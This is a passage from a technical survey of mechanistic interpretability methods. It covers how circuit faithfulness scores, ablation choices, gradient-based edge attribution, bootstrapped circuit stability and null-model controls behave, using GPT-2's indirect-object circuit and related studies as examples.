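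It is still an open question how robust a decomposition should be. The divergence between the decomposed model's predictions and the original's was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial optimisation, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 40 after 320 steps. Some of this may be noise that no decomposition should have to withstand, but Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that substantially better robustness is achievable. They suggest, as a practical standard, that a decomposition should withstand the deletions people would realistically make when they study or edit the model. This may be too lenient for a safety audit, because an auditor may also care about inputs that someone has chosen to make the model fail.

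### Sparse models and neuron circuits

Drori says that these results show a flaw in the pruning algorithm and are little evidence about training with sparse weights. Some of the evidence for sparse training doesn't depend on pruned circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) evaluates individual weights in models including a sparse one from Drori's work, and finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights are interpretable, unlike in the dense models. The failure on long lists doesn't depend on pruned circuits either, since Gao and colleagues observed it in the full model. The claim that sparse models have circuits 16 times smaller is more vulnerable to the pruning flaw, because it relies on the circuit sizes that the mask search found. Drori proposes measuring the difference again with a pruning method that passes a better test of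 faithfulness.

The same reply that described cancelling deletions raises a suspicion, which its writer had not checked, about recent circuits made of neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora and colleagues report that about 200 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B are enough to make verbs agree with their subjects. They score a circuit C in two ways:

faithfulness = (s(C) − s(∅)) / (s(M) − s(∅))

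completeness = (s(rest) − s(∅)) / (s(M) − s(∅))

s is how strongly the model favors the correct form of the verb, M is the full model, ∅ is the model with every node set to its mean, and "rest" is everything except the circuit. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. The circuit of 200 neurons comes close to both scores.

A circuit can also get perfect scores when the effects of the deleted nodes cancel out. In the six-node example, the full model scores 3, the circuit containing the nodes that contribute 4 and −1 also scores 3, and the other four nodes together score 0. The circuit therefore has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, even though it leaves out the two largest nodes.

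Arora and colleagues choose neurons in a way that makes such a circuit much less likely. They estimate each neuron's effect in the intact model and take the highest-ranked ones, so they would pick the 7 before the 4. They adjust only the size of the circuit, and no search tunes the deletions to the output. Drori expects attribution graphs to be more faithful than masked circuits for much the same reason, but adds that someone should check. Cancellation could still occur by accident among the thousands of neurons outside the circuit. Neither score would detect it, but restoring selected groups of those neurons and checking whether the verb changes would.

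## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2: one behaviour, many diagrams and scores

Researchers have tested circuit scores most often on one behaviour of GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019 that has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. A typical prompt begins "When Mary and John went to the store" and ends with "John gave a drink to", and GPT-2 small correctly continues it with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". Many groups have drawn circuits for this behaviour, so comparing them can help show how much a diagram and its score depend on the method.

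### The published circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) uses 15 sentence templates filled with random names, places and objects. It measures the logit difference, which is the correct name's logit minus the other name's. The difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the correct name 99.3 per cent of the time.

They worked backwards from the output with path patching and arrived at a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes.

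| Class of head | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction heads | Use that copy to send the same signal as the duplicate token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | Carry the signal to the last token and turn the name movers away from "John" |
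| Name mover heads | Attend to "Mary" from the last token and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name mover heads | Take over if a researcher disables the name movers |

If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, as the circuit implies, it should make more mistakes when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues inserted "Mary had a good day" before the final sentence, and the model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23 per cent of the time. With an extra sentence about John instead, this happened 0.4 per cent of the time. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit.

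The diagram also omits all the MLPs, which Wang and colleagues left active when they tested it. The model can still do the task when any single MLP after the first is removed, but not when all of them are removed. Testing them one at a time therefore misses their joint contribution.

### The faithfulness score

The usual measure of behavioural faithfulness has the same form as the score that Arora and colleagues used for circuits of neurons, but with corrupted prompts as the baseline. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, write it as

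faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

where m is the circuit's score on the task, b is the full model's score on the original prompts, and b′ is the full model's score on corrupted prompts. For this task they corrupt a prompt by changing the second "John" to a third name, which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. If b is 4, b′ is 1 and m is 3.4, the circuit's faithfulness is 2.4/3, or 80 per cent.

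Wang and colleagues used the simpler ratio m/b, which gives the same result when b′ is zero. Their circuit's average logit difference differed from the model's 3.56 by 0.46, so its score was 87 per cent.

A score can exceed 100 per cent because some parts of the model reduce the logit difference between the correct and wrong names. If the helpful heads add 6 to this difference and the negative name movers subtract 2, the full model's difference is 4. A circuit with only the helpful heads has a difference of 6, so it scores 150 per cent. This is as far from the model's behaviour as a score of 50 per cent. A negative score means the circuit gives the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one.

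A circuit can also score near 100 per cent and still be incomplete. Wang and colleagues built a cruder circuit with no backup or negative name movers, and its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, closer than that of the full circuit. To detect such omissions, they disabled the same heads in the circuit and in the model and compared the results. When its name movers are disabled, the model loses only 5 per cent of its logit difference, because the backup heads, which the cruder circuit lacks, take over.

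The full circuit passed this test when they disabled random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference, and the crude circuit did about as badly.

### Six choices in an ablation experiment

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six ways in which such experiments vary:

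| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Heads and MLPs, the separate inputs of each head, neurons, or features |
| Component | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output |
| Replacement value | Zero, random noise, a mean, or a value from another prompt |
| Token positions | All of them, or only specific ones |
| Direction | Remove the signal from a clean run, or restore it in a corrupted run |
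| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

They compared seven published studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

The 87 per cent came from replacing nodes outside the circuit with their means, position by position. But the circuit is a set of edges, and keeping a node keeps all its outgoing edges, including those that the diagram leaves out. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the median score rose well above 100 per cent. Other changes also moved the score:

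| Change to the experiment | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Take replacement values from single prompts, not a mean | Lower |
| Treat all token positions alike | Lower |
| Calculate the mean from more prompts | Higher |
| Use only sentences that name the subject first ("John and Mary ... John") | Higher than with the other order |
| Average the percentages for each prompt, instead of dividing the averages | Substantially higher |

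The last change is only in the arithmetic. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.25, or 89 per cent. Averaging the percentages for each prompt, 75 and 200, gives 137.5 per cent.

Extra edges can also raise a score. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested circuits for copying a sequence and found that keeping every outgoing edge of the selected nodes raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected edges. Much of the accuracy in that task depended on the unselected edges, whereas in the indirect-object circuit they seem, on balance, to reduce the preference for the correct name.

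Scores for single prompts vary even more. Miller and colleagues found some in the tens of thousands of per cent, and they worry that a circuit might match the model on average only because very high and very low scores balance out. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) reply in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that most of the extreme scores arise because the formula divides by the model's own effect, which can be close to zero. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the score is 20,000 per cent, although the circuit is off by only 1.99. They find that the worst scores occur where the model's effect is small. This explains the extremes, but in Miller and colleagues' tests the middle half of the scores also spanned up to 50 percentage points, which a few extreme prompts cannot cause.

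The choice of ablation can even change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so how it works is already known. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge, from the input to an attention head, carries only the position of each token. Positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing this edge's value with one from another prompt changes nothing, and the correct circuit leaves the edge out. Replacing the value with zero destroys the position information, so the correct circuit then includes the edge.

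Earlier researchers tested three discovery algorithms against the circuit for zero ablation, although the algorithms used values from other prompts. All three appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for the reference circuit and the algorithms, and had every algorithm ablate edges, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

The choice of ablation also affects which circuit is found in GPT-2. Under zero ablation, the circuit must include everything needed to produce "Mary", including the components that make the model predict a name at all. Replacing activations by their average over similar sentences with other names preserves the prediction of a name, so the circuit only needs the components that determine which name.

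### Estimating 32,491 effects from a gradient

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges at the level of heads and MLPs, and testing each one by intervention requires a separate run. Edge attribution patching estimates all their effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. The score of the edge from u to v is

score(u→v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are u's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts. L is a loss, here the logit difference with its sign reversed, and ∇ᵥL is the rate at which it changes with v's input on the clean prompt. If corrupting the edge changes u's output by 3 and each unit of change adds 0.2 to the loss, the score is 0.6.

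The estimate assumes that this rate is constant over the whole change. Suppose the logit difference rises with z until z reaches 1 and then stays at 1. If z is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, corrupting the edge lowers the logit difference from 1 to 0. But the curve is flat at z = 3, so the gradient and the score are both zero. An algorithm that keeps the highest-scoring edges will drop this one and leave a hidden edge.

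Hanna and colleagues therefore adapted integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at several points between the two prompts. They use five points, which in the example are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The slope is 1 at the first point and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.2 and the size of the score is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. This is less than the true effect of 1, but large enough for the edge to be noticed.

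The method blends the token embeddings of the two prompts, so the example assumes that z moves evenly from 0 to 3 as the blend changes. If z moves unevenly, a plain average gives some slopes too much weight. Wu and colleagues weight each slope by how far the activation moves in that step. They prove that when several branches simply add up, their score always ranks the branches by the size of their effects, while integrated gradients can get the order wrong.

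Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. On subject-verb agreement, plain edge attribution patching produced no useful circuit until it included 1,000 edges. The method scored the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP too low, although the task needs that edge, and it included many heads that had no path from the input. Removing those heads left its circuits of 100 and 200 edges empty. Using integrated gradients solved this problem.

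On the indirect-object task, however, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when they used the logit difference, while circuits chosen by real interventions quickly passed 0.8. So flat gradients cannot be the only source of error.

### Why overlap with a known circuit is a poor test

Researchers often judge a discovery method by how much of the published circuit it recovers. This comparison is quick, but it treats every edge as equally important. Two 100-edge circuits that share 99 edges have a Jaccard index of 0.98, but if one lacks the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP, it may fail while the other works.

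Hanna and colleagues found a similar problem when they ran circuits on each other's tasks. One circuit is for naming the category a word belongs to ("diamonds, and other" → "gems"), and another is for naming the country of a given capital. The two circuits' nodes have a Jaccard index of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task. Overlap is the same in both directions, so no measure of it could predict both results.

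A circuit can also reproduce the behaviour while missing many of the published heads. *CircuitKIT* (2026) ran six discovery algorithms on the indirect-object task and compared each one's top 15 nodes with 15 heads from the published circuit. Three variants of edge attribution patching recovered the behaviour perfectly in a patching test, but found only 9 or 10 of the 15 heads. The algorithms may have left out the other heads by mistake, or those heads may not be necessary to pass this patching test. Miller and colleagues point out that a reference circuit found with one kind of ablation is not necessarily the right answer for a method that uses another.

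This circuit is now so well known that it is an even weaker test for AI agents that do interpretability research. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a description by GPT-5 that names the main classes of heads and refers to the original work, but credits it to the wrong organisation. An agent with this knowledge could match the published circuit from memory without analysing the model.

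### How much the circuit changes with the data

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) treat a discovered circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts and measure how much it varies. They drew 100 new datasets from the original by bootstrapping (picking prompts at random with replacement) and ran the whole discovery process on each. They then calculated the Jaccard index of the edges for every pair of circuits. They also repeated the process with paraphrased prompts. Circuit error in the table is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the model give different answers.

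| Model, indirect-object task | Overlap, resampled | Error, resampled | Overlap, paraphrased | Error, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.18 |

In GPT-2 small, two circuits from resampled data typically share two thirds of their combined edges. The overlap is much lower for the Llama models, but those circuits give a different answer from the model on about two thirds of prompts. These results show that the procedure fails on the Llama models, and are little evidence of how stable a working circuit would be. Surprisingly, rewording the prompts changes the circuits less than resampling them does, but the error rates differ so much between the two experiments that they are hard to compare.

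The Jaccard index also depends heavily on circuit size. GPT-2 small's circuits for subject-verb agreement scored a perfect 1.00, but the circuits that Méloux and colleagues list for that task under the same settings have a single edge.

Changing the method had a larger effect than changing the data. In GPT-2 small, one variant of integrated gradients gave an indirect-object circuit whose overlap with the most typical circuit was 0.042. It had 5 edges and the typical circuit had 20, so the two shared only one, which is a real disagreement about which edges matter. In Llama 3.2 1B, the lowest overlap was 0.016, between circuits of 448 and 7 edges. Since 7/448 is 0.016, the large circuit must contain all of the small one, and the low score mostly reflects a disagreement about how many edges to keep.

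To find the source of the variation, Méloux and colleagues measured the effect of every edge in GPT-2 small by intervening on it, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean, and it often exceeded the mean when the effects were estimated with edge attribution patching. Averaging over prompts reduces the uncertainty, to about 10 per cent after 100 independent prompts if the standard deviation equals the mean. But with a cut-off, even a small error in an edge's score can determine whether the edge is kept. If two edges have true scores of 1.00 and 0.98 and only one can stay, an uncertainty of 10 per cent makes the choice between them nearly random.

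### Choosing edges more carefully

Bootstrapping can also help to choose the edges. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, tried this on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a standard set of models and tasks for comparing circuit methods. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, 9.1 per cent of edges with non-negligible scores changed sign between samples, so they seemed to help on some samples and to hurt on others. To filter out unstable edges, they scored every edge on 10 bootstrapped datasets and kept it only if an interval around its average score lay entirely on one side of a threshold:

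μ ± 1.96 σ/√10

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the 10 scores.

This resembles the significance tests for projected networks, but the interval is too narrow. The standard deviation of the bootstrapped scores already measures the uncertainty of the average, so there is no reason to divide it by √10. With a mean of 1, a standard deviation of 1 and a threshold of zero, the division gives an interval from 0.38 to 1.62, which keeps the edge, whereas the correct interval runs from −0.96 to 2.96 and removes it. With the division, drawing more bootstrapped datasets from the same prompts would narrow the interval further without adding information about the model.

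The benchmark has two scores, both based on a curve of faithfulness against circuit size. The first is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The second is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, and lower is better. On the validation prompts for the indirect-object task, bootstrapping alone had these effects:

| Model | Area under the curve, before → after | Distance from 1, before → after |
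|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 2.93 → 3.19 | 0.041 → 0.097 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 2.26 → 2.62 | 0.025 → 0.285 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.44 → 5.61 | 0.056 → 0.035 |

An area near 3 means that the circuits favour the correct name about three times as strongly as the model does. Leaving out whatever opposes the answer therefore raises a circuit's first score. That makes the score useful for finding the parts that help, but not for describing how the model behaves. Bootstrapping worsened the second score, which measures resemblance to the model, in two of the three models. For GPT-2, Nikankin and colleagues cut the distance from 0.041 to 0.022 by reserving a fixed share of the circuit for edges with positive scores.

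Positive and negative scores can also cancel when a method sums them over token positions, as they can over image positions in Mazur and colleagues' graphs. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, ranked GPT-2's edges for the indirect-object task with and without this cancellation. The top 1 per cent of edges in the two rankings differed by 17.1 per cent, compared with 3.9 per cent between rankings from different subsets of the data. Summing can also favour an edge with a small effect at every position over one with a large effect at a single position.

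They therefore score each edge separately at each position. Sentences differ in length, so a language model first divides them into matching parts, such as the subject or the starting year. On all the tasks tested, circuits that distinguish positions reached high faithfulness with far fewer edges than circuits that don't. This fits the published circuit, in which the duplicate token heads matter at the second "John" and the name movers at the last word. A diagram without positions shows each edge as if it mattered everywhere, although the edge is spurious at most positions.

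Other edges get low scores because they matter only in combination. The four S-inhibition heads affect the answer only by changing where the name movers attend. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, found that edge attribution patching drops some of these heads when it deletes most edges. When they used it to remove only the lowest-scoring edges, then trained a mask to choose among the rest, the circuit kept all four heads.

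| Method, with about 94 per cent of edges deleted | Logit difference | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 3.13 | 4 |
| Trained mask | 3.48 | 2,921 |
| Hybrid | 3.42 | 1,579 |

Gu and colleagues tested only this task in this model. Their second step optimises a mask, so a good score could also come from deletions whose effects cancel out. Wang and colleagues provide independent evidence for the S-inhibition heads, showing that patching these heads' path to the name movers shifts attention back towards "John".

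Another response is to report the uncertainty along with the circuit. *CIRCUS* (2026) repeats the analysis under many settings and sorts edges into a core, a contingent group and noise, based on how often they survive. *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims to guarantee that adding or removing a few examples won't change the circuit. An edge can be stable in either sense and still be wrong, because an error shared by every setting will appear in every circuit.

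### Noise, redundancy or an ill-posed question

If the variation is noise, there is one right circuit and the methods estimate it badly. More prompts and better estimates should then make the circuits converge. The best evidence for this is that better estimates reduce the variation, which would not happen if all of it came from the model. Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and found that circuits from their weighted gradients overlapped at least as much as those from integrated gradients, and often more, with similar faithfulness.

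A second possibility is that the model contains several mechanisms that can do the same job, and each circuit captures some of them. The backup name movers are direct evidence of this redundancy. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* makes the most thorough case, using 75 circuits from five models. In its task, the model sees "A B C D ... A B C" and has to continue with "D". The circuits came from prompts with common or rare tokens and looked different, but edges found with one kind of token also worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most conditions were enough for at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The tests can detect a difference in mechanism, as they did in small transformers trained to use two separate rules.

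Wang and colleagues point out that if either of two identical circuits can produce the answer, each is perfectly faithful alone but incomplete, so a correct diagram has to include both.

The third reading is that "the circuit for this task" does not refer to a single circuit. The clearest support comes from Miller and colleagues' compiled transformer, where the program is known and there is no noise, yet two different circuits are correct, each for a different kind of ablation. The circuit can also depend on the prompts. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found two groups of sentence templates whose circuits overlapped heavily within each group and almost not at all between them. An average over both groups would describe a circuit that the model may never use on any one sentence. That average could still be stable from one mixed dataset to the next, which may be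 why paraphrasing changed so little in Méloux and colleagues' experiment.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) provides evidence against treating all the variation as redundancy. It varied the ablation, metric, prompts, circuit size and other defensible choices in a model with the same numbers of heads and MLPs as GPT-2 small. The resulting circuits were more alike than random ones of the same size, but they hardly agreed in function, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.0146 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). This is compatible with the result of *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which kept the discovery algorithm fixed and changed only the tokens. Circuits can be interchangeable when the inputs vary slightly and still do different things when researchers change what the circuit is required to do.

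An experiment could separate the three explanations. If a researcher keeps the templates, ablation and metric fixed and increases the number of prompts, differences due to noise should shrink. If several circuits remain, disabling one in the full model would show whether another takes over, as the backup heads do. More data will not remove differences that appear only when the researcher changes the templates or the ablation, because those changes alter the question being asked.

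## Testing circuits against chance: random networks, random circuits and rewired graphs

A circuit's score is hard to interpret without knowing what a meaningless circuit would score. Network scientists use null models to answer this kind of question. For example, they can ask how many bills two legislators would both sponsor if they picked at random, which makes sense because the legislators could have sponsored other bills. Nothing in a trained network corresponds to that choice, because the edges of an attribution graph come from exact arithmetic on fixed weights, and repeating the calculation on the same prompt gives the same edges.

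*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes asking instead what the same method would report on a system that lacks the claimed mechanism. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond, because it did not correct for testing many places at once. To guard against such results, a researcher applies the method to B comparison systems and calculates

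p = (1 + number of comparison systems that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

With 100 comparison systems, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. The meaning of a low p-value depends on how the researcher built the comparison systems.

| Null | What stays fixed | What becomes random | Error it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | The architecture, the method and the text | The network's weights | The method finds structure even in a network that has learned nothing |
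| Random circuits | The trained model and the circuit's size | Which edges the circuit contains | Most circuits of that size would score as well |
| Rewired graphs | How many edges enter and leave each node | Which nodes the edges join | Two graphs agree only because some nodes have many edges |

### Random weights

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tests probes, simple classifiers that predict a label from a model's activations. Probes at every layer of the language model BERT distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance. But they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes at the same layer of 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, only probes at the middle layers significantly outperformed those on the random copies. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in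 the token embeddings and survives passing through random layers.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this control to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared each trained model with three randomised versions. One was the model before training. For the other two, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, replacing the token embeddings as well in one version and keeping them in the other. A further control kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred.

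A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 features from each autoencoder, based on texts that activate the feature. It then used only the explanation to judge whether the words marked in other texts had activated the feature. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. In the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control with inconsistent embeddings stayed near 0.5. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored relatively low.

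A random network can do well because its input already has structure. If every word has its own embedding, multiplying all the embeddings by one random matrix usually leaves them distinguishable, so an autoencoder can still find a direction for each common word. In toy models, Heap and colleagues found that random layers can preserve such structure or strengthen it. They leave open which of these effects explains their result.

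Commenters in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update* accepted the finding but attributed it to the scoring. Features that fire on a single word are the easiest to explain, and one commenter found only such features among the examples they checked from random models. Another would "strongly bet" that features from random networks are much worse in quality. The thread also quotes a 2023 Anthropic experiment on a one-layer model with random weights, in which the researchers could make little sense of any features except the single-word ones.

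Heap and colleagues' own data support the critics on this point. They measured how widely each feature's activity spreads across tokens by its entropy, which is 0 bits for a feature that fires on one token and 3 bits for one spread evenly over eight. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models and tended to stay lower in the randomised ones. The trained models therefore seem to have more complex features, a difference the usual score does not reflect.

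In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran the opposite control, keeping the language model trained and fixing part of the autoencoder at random values, such as the directions its features write to or the patterns that activate them. In one version, the directions could move only slightly. These constrained autoencoders came close to fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on finding features for known concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). The editing result is the biggest problem for summary graphs, because researchers often treat a successful edit as proof that a feature is real.

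Both studies tested features but not the edges between them. A random network would also yield a graph with plausible labels and exactly calculated edges, and it would be useful to know how convincing such a graph looks.

### Masks over untrained networks

Random weights are an especially important control when researchers use an optimiser to find the circuit. Vision research had made Drori suspicious of pruning by showing that masks could work even on untrained weights.

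Deleting connections can be enough to make an untrained network perform a task. Suppose the task needs a connection of strength 0.5, and the network has ten parallel paths with random strengths between −1 and 1. There are 1,024 ways to choose which paths to keep, and for at least one of them, the strengths of the kept paths will usually add up to within about 0.01 of 0.5. A search over these choices can therefore find a close match to the needed connection, even though the network never learned it.

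So when a mask performs a task in a trained model, the mechanism may come from the search instead of the training. Running the same search on a copy of the model with random weights would help separate the two. If the trained model's circuit is much smaller at the same loss, training has contributed something. But this control can't replace Drori's nonsense task, because the circuit for that task relies on abilities the model learned, so it would probably also be much smaller than a random network's circuit at the same loss.

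### Random circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) develops five statistical tests for circuits. The table gives their null hypotheses and the settings used in the paper.

| Test | Null hypothesis | What a good circuit should do |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full model on 40 to 60 per cent of prompts | Fit the null |
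| Independence | After removing the circuit, the score of what remains is unrelated to the full model's score | Fit the null |
| Minimality | Removing a given edge matters more than removing an irrelevant one, over 90 per cent of the time | Fit the null for every edge |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than at most 90 per cent of random circuits | Reject the null |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one at most 90 per cent of the time | Reject the null |

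To get examples of irrelevant edges for the minimality test, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, delete one of the new edges and record how much the score changes. They repeat this up to 10,000 times to see how large a change an irrelevant edge can cause, and they apply a Bonferroni correction.

A circuit passes the first three tests when the data do not reject the null hypothesis, so a small sample makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a bad circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests. The equivalence test also doesn't measure how far the circuit's scores are from the model's. If the model scores 4 on every prompt and the circuit alternates between 0 and 8, the circuit passes because it outscores the model half the time.

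Two of the six circuits tested came from transformers compiled from known programs, and these fitted all three ideal hypotheses. The other four were circuits that researchers had found in trained models. The induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence, passed the independence and minimality tests. A circuit for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The indirect-object circuit and the year-comparison circuit, both from GPT-2 small, passed none of the three tests. About half the edges in the year-comparison circuit could be removed without making it less faithful, as could about 20 per cent of those in the indirect-object circuit.

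All four circuits did better on the sufficiency test. With 100 random circuits and a significance level of 0.05, a circuit has to beat at least 96 of them. The two GPT-2 circuits passed even when the random circuits contained 90 per cent of the model's edges. The other two passed against random circuits containing 30 per cent of the edges.

Random circuits are a weak baseline. If a task needs 50 particular edges, a random circuit that keeps each edge with 90 per cent probability will contain all 50 only about once in 200 tries. A circuit can therefore beat most random ones by including the necessary edges, even if it also includes many useless ones. The comparison is even weaker when an optimiser selected the circuit, because the random circuits were not optimised. For example, Drori's nonsense circuit would beat almost any random choice of 30 nodes.

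In the partial necessity test, removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing random circuits drawn from the rest of the model. This was not always true when the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model. When Shi and colleagues replaced the removed values with values from a corrupted prompt, removing the entire model did less damage than removing only the circuit for both GPT-2 tasks. This did not happen when they used zeros instead. They conclude that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit.

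*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls these tests the closest existing version of the practice it recommends. No later study appears to have repeated the full set, but researchers have used parts of it. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, random circuits with the same number of edges scored between 0 and 0.004 on subject-verb agreement in five models. The paper also tested circuits that worked well on another task, copying a sequence. These are a stricter comparison than random circuits because they contain working parts of the model and are wrong only for the task. They scored at most 0.022 in three of the models but up to 0.173 in the smallest.

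Researchers cannot choose between redundant circuits by comparing them with chance if each circuit is sufficient alone. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows how an intervention can reveal what each circuit leaves out. Suppose nodes A and B both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. If the input is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1, the model outputs 1, but a circuit with only B still predicts 0 because it omits A.

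### Rewired graphs

Rewiring tests whether a graph has the right connections, given how many each node has. Suppose one gene is controlled by nearly every other gene in a cell. A method that always names this gene as a target will usually be right, even if it uses no other information about the cell. It will score just as well against randomly rewired networks that keep each gene's number of incoming and outgoing edges, which shows that its accuracy comes from those edge counts alone.

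Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, used this null on simulated data, where the true connections were known. They simulated cells with 128 genes and a fixed regulatory network, and trained a model to predict how altering one gene affects a cell. They used relevance propagation to trace each prediction back to the model's inputs, and checked whether the genes with the highest relevance were the direct targets of the altered gene. They compared the result with the results for 999 rewired versions of the gene network, leaving the relevance scores unchanged.

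Relevance traced back to the altered gene's own activity matched the real network better than it matched the rewired ones, with a p-value of 0.001, the lowest possible with 999 rewirings. But the match was modest, and this kind of relevance did not reveal whether a gene raises or lowers its target.

Biologists rarely know a whole gene network, so Rezaei Jafari and colleagues repeated the test with much less information. For each altered gene, they revealed only which of the six most strongly affected genes were direct targets. All the scores clearly beat two simpler controls, one with random targets and one with the altered genes swapped around. Early in training, the relevance scores also beat those from untrained networks. But none of the scores they tested did significantly better against the real network than against the rewired ones. The scores picked out genes that respond strongly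 but did not separate direct targets from genes further down a chain, so an analyst who ran only the simpler controls would have reported rerouted edges as significant.

This design needs a reference network, which nobody has for a language model. A researcher could instead rewire the attribution graph itself and test whether some pattern, such as two nodes feeding a third, is more common than expected. *People, Places & Things* (2026), a study of research and development networks, describes two problems that would also arise here. Rewiring can create impossible edges, such as a citation of a paper that does not exist yet or, in an attribution graph, an edge from a later layer to an earlier one. Deleting these removes more edges from the random graphs than from the real one, which can make ordinary patterns look unusually common. Also, as in projected networks, if rewiring preserves each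 node's number of inputs and outputs, some counts, such as the number of nodes with at least three inputs, are the same in every random graph.

No published work appears to apply a backbone filter or a rewiring null directly to a language model's attribution graph. The closest is *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which counts three-node patterns in attribution graphs of a model answering questions from retrieved documents. It compares 500 correct answers with 500 wrong ones on each of three sets of questions, but does not compare the graphs with random ones. The graphs of correct answers have more edges and fewer groups of three nodes with no edges among them. The second difference may simply follow from the first. If a fifth of all pairs of nodes are connected at random, 51 per cent of three-node groups have no edges (0.8³). If three tenths are connected,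 34 per cent have none. A comparison with random graphs that have the same number of edges would show whether the number of edges alone explains the second difference.

### The disparity filter on an attribution graph

The disparity filter would be easy to apply, because pruning already calculates each input's share by dividing each row of an attribution graph by its total. Suppose a hypothetical feature C has 100 inputs, one of which has a 5 per cent share. That input's p-value is 0.95⁹⁹, or about 0.006, so the filter keeps it at a significance level of 0.05. A second hypothetical feature, D, has three inputs with a third each. Each input's p-value is (2/3)², or about 0.44, so the filter deletes all three.

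The deleted inputs may be essential. If three inputs each add 4 to D, and D fires only when the total exceeds 10, removing any one of them stops D from firing. One of three inputs would need a share of at least 78 per cent to pass. The input to C might be irrelevant, because C could fire almost as strongly without it.

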